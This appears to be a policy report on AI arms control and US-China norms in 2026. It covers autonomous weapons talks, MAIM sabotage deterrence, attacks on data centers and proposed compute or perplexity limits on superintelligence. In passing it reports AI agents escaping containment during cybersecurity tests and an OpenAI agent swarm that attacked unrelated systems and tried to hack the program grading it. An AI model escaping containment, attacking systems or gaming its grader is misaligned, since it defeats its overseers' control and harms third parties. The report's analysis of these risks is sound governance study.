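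The majority made a series of concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

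They have until 2028 to do so. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. The pessimistic view is closer to the truth, because either Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules at the end of the two years.

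In 2018 China said it favored banning the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once launched. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so banning it would constrain them little. China's definition left out weapons that choose their own targets but can still be stopped, and a ban on those would constrain armies much more.

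Løvold thinks states that want rules must now pursue them outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, after the same convention failed to produce a ban. Many states would probably sign a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. Without the main producers, though, it would mainly bind states that were not going to build many of these weapons.

Campaigners say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, though not widely. The technology may not yet have been cheap or reliable enough, which is at least as likely an explanation as restraint. Neither the United States nor Russia has offered to hold back if the other does.

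### The American and Chinese steps of 2026

The September summit in Washington produced a plan for talks on AI but no limit on its use. Earlier that week, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first in this new series, but American and Chinese officials had held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

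Presidents Trump and Xi sounded far apart in public. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes these remarks as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

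Two days later both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents.

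Using the channel means giving up some secrecy, because a useful report may reveal that a government's own systems failed or that it has noticed an intrusion. A government could also stay silent, and its rival might never learn of the incident. The American and Soviet navies had an easier task after 1972, since both crews had usually seen the incident in dispute.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, on the day they joined Putin in a declaration on nuclear war. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that the two leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. He described it as one of the main achievements of the trip, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) recounts. He used "SI", short for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. His descriptions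 of the understanding differ in what they would cover:

| Bessent's words | An AI-controlled drone strike on one vehicle | A large attack that a general orders and AI then runs |
|---|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Needs a human | Needs humans throughout |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
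| No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Probably allowed | Allowed |

The understanding could be read so strictly that a single autonomous drone would break it, or so loosely that one officer could approve a campaign and leave every later decision to software. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and may not have meant to draw these distinctions, but his is the only detailed description available. China's account of the meeting referred more generally to human control over AI, and no written statement included the agreement as Bessent described it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

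Being "involved" and having "control" are also different standards. A soldier who has a few seconds to approve each target an AI system proposes is involved but controls very little. An officer who sets strict limits on an autonomous weapon and can recall it may control it fairly well without being involved in each attack.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement of 2024, but there is less evidence that both governments agreed to it. The two governments published matching accounts after Lima. After Shenzhen, an American official described a promise that did not clearly appear in the Chinese account. The confusion over the New START handshake in February 2026 began similarly.

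As far as outsiders can tell, neither side has slowed its military use of AI as a result. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding, and that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centers abroad. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi had also agreed in September to use the term "super intelligence". That could cause trouble later, because if the phrase already means any AI, two governments that want to limit AI far more capable than people will need another name for it.

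### How the norms compare

| Norm | What it would stop | Would a rival see a breach? | Critical states missing | Known cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Careless development and use | Rarely | China, Russia | None |
| Principles agreed in Spain, 2026 | Unclear responsibility for AI weapons | Rarely | United States, China, Russia | None |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Nuclear launch by machine | Probably not before a launch | Russia | None |
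| Incident channel, 2026 | Keeping some incidents secret | Only if it learned of the incident another way | Russia | None |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Major attacks without human involvement | Rarely | Russia, and China's terms are unclear | None |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | Depends on the rule, but often no | None missing from the talks, though Russia and the United States resist binding rules | None |

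The last column is the most discouraging. The United States at least gave up a submarine's missile tubes to keep to SALT II, but no government is known to have canceled a weapon, redesigned a command system or called off an operation because of a declared norm on military AI. The norms are young, and a government might not publicize such a sacrifice. Even so, most of the norms fail the first question, so governments have had little to give up.

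Violations of almost any rule of this kind are hard to detect. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that identified banned Soviet missiles under the 1987 treaty. No comparable instrument can show how an AI system will behave. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give results that experts everywhere would accept. Human control is even harder to verify, because it depends on what an officer knew and had time to consider. After an attack, the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

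Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. The incident channel is one such measure. This is a sensible start, but openness about military software is itself a concession, and the inspection problem between the world wars suggests that governments will resist openness when it exposes their weaknesses.

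### Cheap talk or a focal point

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Whether such a message can change behavior depends on what the two sides want.

Talk does not change the outcome of a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 5 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for being cheated. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 3*p* from holding back and 4*p* + 1 from cheating. Cheating is better whatever *p* is, so a promise that raises *p* does not change the state's choice. A state that plans to cheat will readily make the same promise.

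Suppose instead that cheating alone is worth only 2, because automating the decision is dangerous for the state that does it. Cheating then gives *p* + 1, and holding back is better if *p* is above one half. A state that was 40% confident in its rival's restraint would automate its own forces, so a promise that raised its confidence to 60% would change its decision, even though the rival gave up nothing by making the promise. Repeated encounters can make promises useful in the harder game too, but only if each side would detect enough cheating to make restraint the better choice.

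Nuclear launch is probably closer to the easier game. Neither the United States nor China gains much by giving the decision to a machine, but each might be tempted if it thought the other was doing so to save time. The Lima statement could help there, and it requires so little that both sides can believe it. Autonomous drones are closer to the harder game. A jam-proof drone is useful whether or not the enemy has one, so declarations about them are less believable. Declared norms therefore seem most credible where states had the least desire to break them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes they will restrain AI.

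On a more hopeful view, these statements are converging on a focal point. The three Western nuclear powers promised human control in 2022, the Seoul summit repeated the idea for nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi adopted it in Lima. Xi used the phrase again beside Trump in September 2026. When negotiators next need a starting point, "a human must decide" will be an obvious one. For a single act such as launching a nuclear missile, this rule marks a difference of kind rather than degree. It is much vaguer for "major" operations, because somebody has to decide how large an operation must be to count as major and how much a human must do.

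There is some precedent for turning a declared norm into a treaty. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit began as a UN resolution, but neither superpower badly wanted such weapons, so it is a better precedent for a treaty on AI in nuclear launch decisions than for one on drones. The 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi on commercial hacking is a less encouraging comparison, since it also began with a leaders' announcement about conduct that was hard to prove, and it soon broke down.

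Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar progression to the UN Security Council in September 2026. States would begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system. The difficult step is from agreement to verification, which no declared norm on military AI has reached.

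Russia's conduct in Geneva is some evidence that nonbinding language can matter. The final text already gave Russia a veto and bound nobody, yet its diplomats reportedly held out until half past three in the morning to remove "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". They would have had little reason to do so if they thought the wording would not affect what other states demanded later. Their resistance also suggests that the great powers understand how focal points work and will try to keep unwelcome ones from forming.

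On present evidence, the general principles are better described as talk without commitment, and the promise on nuclear launch has the best chance of becoming something firmer. The Shenzhen understanding could remain talk or become a firm commitment. It would look more serious if both governments published the same sentence, as they did after Lima, or if their officers agreed on what counts as a major operation. The incident channel may give an earlier indication, because a government that used it to report a failure its rival had not discovered would be putting itself at a real disadvantage.

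## Could a norm against sabotaging AI projects form?

The declared norms on military AI cover how armies use the technology. None protects an AI project from a rival that wants to stop it, and the best-known proposal for stability between AI powers depends on these projects staying vulnerable.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm all the others, and that a state that built it and lost control would endanger them too. Rivals would have reason to act in either case. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, and states that expect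 this are discouraged from making one.

A government would first spy on an AI project, then covertly sabotage its training runs, the long computations that produce a model. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose sparing AI services that consumers use.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the claim that the threat of sabotage would work into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that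 the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate that the threat works only if all three steps hold.

AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, but there is little sign that this deters anyone yet. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that most leading AI companies are planning for fully automated AI research. This is the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want the threat of sabotage to discourage.

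A norm against all sabotage would remove the threat on which MAIM relies, so its supporters want to reserve sabotage for bids for dominance. The exception could easily swallow the rule. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a rival's project will give the rival lasting dominance, which would cost the government L. Sabotage would stop the project but cost C, including the risk of retaliation. The government gains by attacking if

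pL > C.

If L is 1,000 and C is 20, the government gains by attacking whenever p is above 2%. At that threshold, 98 of every 100 projects it attacked would have been harmless. C is probably much higher for a missile strike on a nuclear power. If C were 500, the government would wait until it thought dominance more likely than not. The exception is therefore most dangerous for covert sabotage, where C is lowest.

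### Self-defense or coercion

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage that pursuit is self-defense. They add that a bid for superintelligence could count as an act of war.

International law so far gives little support for sabotaging AI projects. The United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defense against an armed attack, and many governments extend that right to imminent attacks, but building an AI system is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. This legal objection matters most for missile strikes, since lawyers might not regard a cyber operation that slows a training run as a use of force.

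Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff on which MAIM is loosely modeled, would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms do change, but this example partly undercuts their argument. While the superpowers came to rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation, the taboo against using the weapons grew stronger. Governments never came to accept a nuclear first strike as legitimate, and MAIM needs them to accept something closer to a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja's other comparison, American action against Iran's nuclear program, shows that a powerful state may attack a program it fears, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

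In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, which is the opposite of MAIM. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI and protection against attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

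Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces sudden defeat. If he is wrong, a government that saw defeat coming would probably break its commitment just when the other side most needed it. MAIM has a related weakness, because governments may not be able to tell when defeat is coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, and that their proposed transparency measures would reduce them.

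The two camps disagree most sharply about protecting data centers. Mazarr thinks hiding, dispersing and hardening them makes an attack less tempting, while Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence but shares the concern of *Superintelligence Strategy*'s critics about relying on covert sabotage. It warns that if such sabotage becomes infeasible, a state may consider firing missiles at a data center and risk nuclear escalation. Better cybersecurity could therefore make attacks rarer but more violent, unless the two governments also had some understanding about strikes.

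### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Iran has already attacked data centers with drones and missiles. In March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing the country, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers at two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. According to The Intercept (2026), this was the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. The German broadcaster DW notes that deliberate attacks had already hit other computing infrastructure during the war in Ukraine.

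The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* reports that Iran attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 21 July, and that satellite images supported Iran's claim of the attack. By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, including one Iranian center attacked by the United States, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent. Holistic Resilience, a nonprofit cited in Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus*, says American and Israeli strikes hit at least two data centers in Tehran.

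The damage lasted into September, when Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three groups of data centers in the Emirates, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

These attacks were not meant to stop anyone from developing AI. Iran said it struck Amazon because the company's data centers supported American military and intelligence work. News organizations had reported that the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help choose targets in Iran. It is unclear whether the damaged sites did any of this work.

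The strikes still weaken any norm that would protect data centers in general, because two governments have now treated them as ordinary targets. Iran did offer a justification, which suggests it saw some need for one. But its reasoning could apply to almost any large cloud company. The Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

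American analysts have also begun to discuss attacks on China's AI projects. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that Washington run an exercise on how and when it might intervene to stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, notes that no such strike has occurred. Washington could run an exercise without being close to a decision to attack, but Chinese officials would have reason to take it seriously.

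### Restraint or missing evidence

There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a rival's AI project to slow it down. How much this shows depends on the kind of attack.

Covert sabotage may leave few signs. Engineers could mistake a corrupted training run for a software bug. At Natanz, operators saw normal readings while Stuxnet damaged their centrifuges. A company that discovered an attack might keep quiet to avoid alarming investors, and a government might not want to reveal how it knew. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 30% chance that some government has covertly sabotaged a rival's AI project, and thinks one in five such operations would have become public by now. Hearing of none lowers the estimate only to about 26%. If nine in ten would have become public, the estimate falls to about 4%.

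Suspicious behavior in a model isn't clear evidence of sabotage either. In testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) mentions a report by the security company CrowdStrike that the Chinese model DeepSeek writes less secure code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uighurs. That could be deliberate or an unintended effect of training.

A missile strike on an American or Chinese data center would be impossible to hide, so it is safe to conclude that neither country has struck the other's. But neither has bombed anything else on the other's territory, and fear of war between nuclear powers explains that without any special restraint about AI.

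Restraint in cyberspace would be more informative, because Chinese hackers have entered American infrastructure networks despite the risks. If they were not sabotaging AI laboratories, it might be because Beijing expected Washington to show the same restraint. But they might also prefer to steal from the laboratories, since a spy who damages a project risks losing access to it. Or Beijing may not yet feel threatened enough to sabotage them. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking find no expectation of imminent strategic defeat. The absence of known sabotage therefore mostly reflects a lack of evidence, and any restraint has good explanations other than a norm.

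### What a norm would depend on

The case for a norm rests on five claims about the United States and China:

1. Both countries' AI projects are vulnerable.
2. Both countries are better off if neither attacks.
3. The victim of an attack can notice it and work out who was responsible.
4. Governments control the people and programs that could carry one out.
5. There is a clear line that both sides can recognize.

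Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. The most advanced AI needs data centers that are too large and hot to bury easily, laboratories have poor security, and chip supply chains are fragile. Mazarr objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to MAIM, which has to stop a determined rival. It is a weaker objection to a norm, because a few attacks on power lines or cooling equipment could do enough damage to make both governments want a rule.

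The claim that both sides gain from restraint is more doubtful. A government that is losing the race may see mutual restraint as a promise to let its rival win. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage its rival. Delaney thinks Russia may have even more reason, since it cannot otherwise compete. In the repeated game, the payoff R from mutual restraint is lower for the laggard. But a laggard that can copy the leader's advances within months has less to fear, and CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Both governments probably gain from restraint today, but either could change its mind if the gap widened quickly.

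Most methods of sabotage, other than missile strikes, are hard to attribute. Delaney imagines China secretly hiring American criminals to cut a data center's cables. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a rival could stir up local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need, which would be hard to distinguish from genuine protest. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project no matter who the saboteur would be. But a norm does need it, since nobody can hold an unknown attacker to account. Investigators sometimes identify hackers, as they did with Volt Typhoon, but that case showed that naming the culprit may change little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems a significant gap, and recommends committing in advance to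 responses such as sanctions.

Governments control their missiles much better than they control hackers and contractors. AI has made such control harder. CNAS (2026) reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. If such an agent broke into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might reasonably suspect an American operation. The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents could help if Washington learned of the escape quickly and was willing to admit it. A norm could also require each government to stop and investigate attacks from its territory, whoever started them.

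### Where to draw the line

| Proposed line | Would a breach show? | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No physical strikes on data centers | Yes, at once | Cyberattacks and interference with chip supplies |
| No attacks on civilian AI services | Usually, but the sides may dispute what is civilian | Attacks on military and research systems |
| No tampering with safety systems | Perhaps never | Most other sabotage |
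| No sabotage below an agreed capability level | Only if the victim detects the sabotage | Any attack above that level |

A ban on physical strikes comes closest to the simple "no gas" rule that Schelling admired. Delaney notes that strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, while cyberattacks are already normal. The ban would therefore follow existing practice between the great powers, and so would add little in peacetime, when attacking another country's territory is already illegal. It would matter more in a war over Taiwan, but it would be much harder to keep after the precedent of 2026.

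Protecting civilian AI services has wider appeal. Hendrycks and colleagues would spare them, and *Before parity* proposes that Washington renounce attacks on civilian infrastructure and demand the same of Beijing. But civilian and military users often share a building. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer quoted by The Intercept, says that under the dominant legal view, an entire facility can count as a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action. Another lawyer, Ioannis Kalpouzos, says a center could become a target if it is currently training a model that an army uses in its operations. By that standard, many of the largest AI data centers could lose their protection in a war. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping military computing in separate buildings, as the Pentagon already does for some classified work, but this would also show an enemy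 which buildings to attack.

Tampering with safety systems is the act that both sides have the most reason to avoid. A country that sabotaged the controls on a powerful AI system could endanger itself as well. Each side also fears hidden tampering by the other. Lohn suggests that Beijing may worry about foreign AI that its developers could secretly trigger, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese components could introduce trojan horses into American data centers. A promise not to tamper with safety systems could be believable even if it were hard to check, much like the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

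This kind of sabotage is less tempting than other kinds, but some temptation remains. Delaney points out that China might insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, so that the United States could not trust the model for military work. An attacker trying only to slow a training run could also accidentally damage the model's safeguards. A rule against any change to a rival's model would be safer, but intelligence agencies would be less likely to accept it.

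A ban on sabotage below an agreed capability level fits MAIM best, because it protects ordinary projects while still allowing sabotage of bids for dominance, but it is also the hardest line to define. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* observes that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, the measure negotiators used to limit warships. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists conditions for a useful red line, including that a rival can monitor it and that nobody can do what is forbidden without crossing it.

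Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research with full autonomy. They argue that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But a laboratory could keep a few people in charge of thousands of AI researchers and say that the work was not fully autonomous. Delaney expects a country to approach such a line in small steps, so that no single one provokes an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguous threats can still deter and that governments can clarify them through regular talks. That is plausible for a threat, but for a norm to work, both sides have to know which attacks would break it. If the line were unclear, each government could decide that its own sabotage was permitted. If Washington and Beijing could define the line and monitor whether projects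 had crossed it, they could also agree not to cross it, which would remove the main reason for sabotage.

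## Could states agree to forgo a bid for superintelligence?

A rule against sabotage would require governments to leave their rivals' AI projects alone. To forgo a bid for superintelligence, a government would have to hold back projects in its own country, even though it expects large economic and military gains from AI.

The argument that the United States and China could forgo a bid for superintelligence without a treaty depends on several conditions, all of which must hold at once. Leaders in both countries must see a bid as dangerous, even for the country that makes it. A recognizable line must separate a bid from ordinary progress in AI, and each government must be able to see the other cross it in time to respond. The first to cross must not win outright, so that it would still face a rival that had stopped holding back. Both governments must also be able to make their own companies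 respect the line. A treaty could compensate where some of these conditions were not met, for example by adding inspections.

### Do leaders fear their own projects?

A government that fears a rival will control superintelligence has a reason to race. It has a reason to hold back only if it sees a substantial risk that nobody will be able to control the result. Suppose a successful bid is worth 20, mutual restraint is worth 3, and losing control is worth -50. With a 10% chance of losing control, a bid is still worth 13 on average. Mutual restraint is better only when that chance exceeds about 24%. Even then, a government that expects its rival to race cannot avoid the danger by stopping alone.

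Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In this example, a leader who believed the chance was 10% would race to build superintelligence, while one who believed it was 25% would not.

Amodei has become more worried since. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

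The two governments seem much less afraid of their own companies' projects. Trump and Xi have endorsed human control of AI but set no limit on its development. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. An accident could quickly change these views, as the swarm changed Amodei's, but for now neither government appears to think a bid for superintelligence would endanger the country that makes it.

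### Training compute as the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty limiting training compute. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need state approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

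These limits are precise, but they are below the compute already used to train leading models. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and neither was the largest model of 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies would have to stop training new ones at a scale that was already routine. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

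Better algorithms also make any fixed compute limit less effective over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The proposed treaty therefore also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. But the ban must specify which research it covers, and an idea that makes an ordinary model cheaper to train may also help someone build a dangerous one.

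### Automated AI research as the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, but that line has become harder to use during 2026. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If he is right, the leading companies have already started doing what the line is meant to prevent, and governments would have to decide how much automation is too much.

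Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures that might help: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The first depends heavily on what one counts. If AI writes 95% of a lab's code but people choose every experiment, one could reasonably call the research mostly automated or mostly human.

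Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the world must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. That limit would permit a great deal of automation, and it has the same weakness as the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, because a person can be present without controlling much.

Even people with access to the evidence find it hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers at both METR and Anthropic report significant uncertainty about what the evidence means. A foreign intelligence agency with far less access probably could not tell whether a rival had crossed the line.

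### Perplexity as the line

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

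Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI's capabilities come mostly from this kind of prediction, so developers could use perplexity to compare their progress and set safety standards. He expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

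Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a broader version. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they propose a series of conditional pauses, not a promise to forgo it.

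Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, which is that a better algorithm lowers a model's loss even if the amount of compute stays the same. A limit on loss would therefore not wear away as algorithms improved. Its main defect is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems, and this can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's reply of 4 December:

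| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of these models at predicting text, but it scored 12 points below o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

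Kaplan also argued that developers could game the measure by changing their mix of training data or the format of the test, which would change the result without changing what the model can do. A strict limit on loss would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second falls inside Pachocki's window. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that, for this reason, Anthropic's models would look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Dividing by the number of characters would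 solve that problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of their training data.

The numbers still have some use despite these objections. Mowshowitz thinks they are informative even if outsiders can compare only models from the same company, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Kaplan himself wants to combine several measures and share data with OpenAI. But a combined index would be less like the simple limits that Schelling thought rivals could settle on without talking. The engineers who know most about these models do not yet agree on what to measure, so two governments are unlikely to arrive at the same limit independently.

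The exchange did show some reciprocity between competitors. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve even though it gave rivals a clearer picture of the company's progress, and Kaplan published Anthropic's 12 days later. Both companies gave up some secrecy, but neither slowed its AI development.

### What outsiders can observe

Scher and colleagues think governments could verify limits on AI because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. States would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. The table shows how much a rival could learn about each part of an AI project.

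| What a rival wants to know | How it could find out | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Production records, supply chain tracking | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing |
| Electricity use | Power consumption monitoring | Whether the power goes to training or to serving customers |
| Buildings | Satellite photographs | The equipment and programs inside |
| Algorithms | Spies, whistleblowers, published research | Most unpublished advances |
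| Use of compute | Company disclosures, monitoring of the chips | Whatever the owner conceals, unless rivals can inspect |

Outsiders could not check compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A leading AI chip of 2025 could perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A company with 100,000 such chips could reach the limit in about six days using only 1% of them, and its building and electricity bill would look the same as before.

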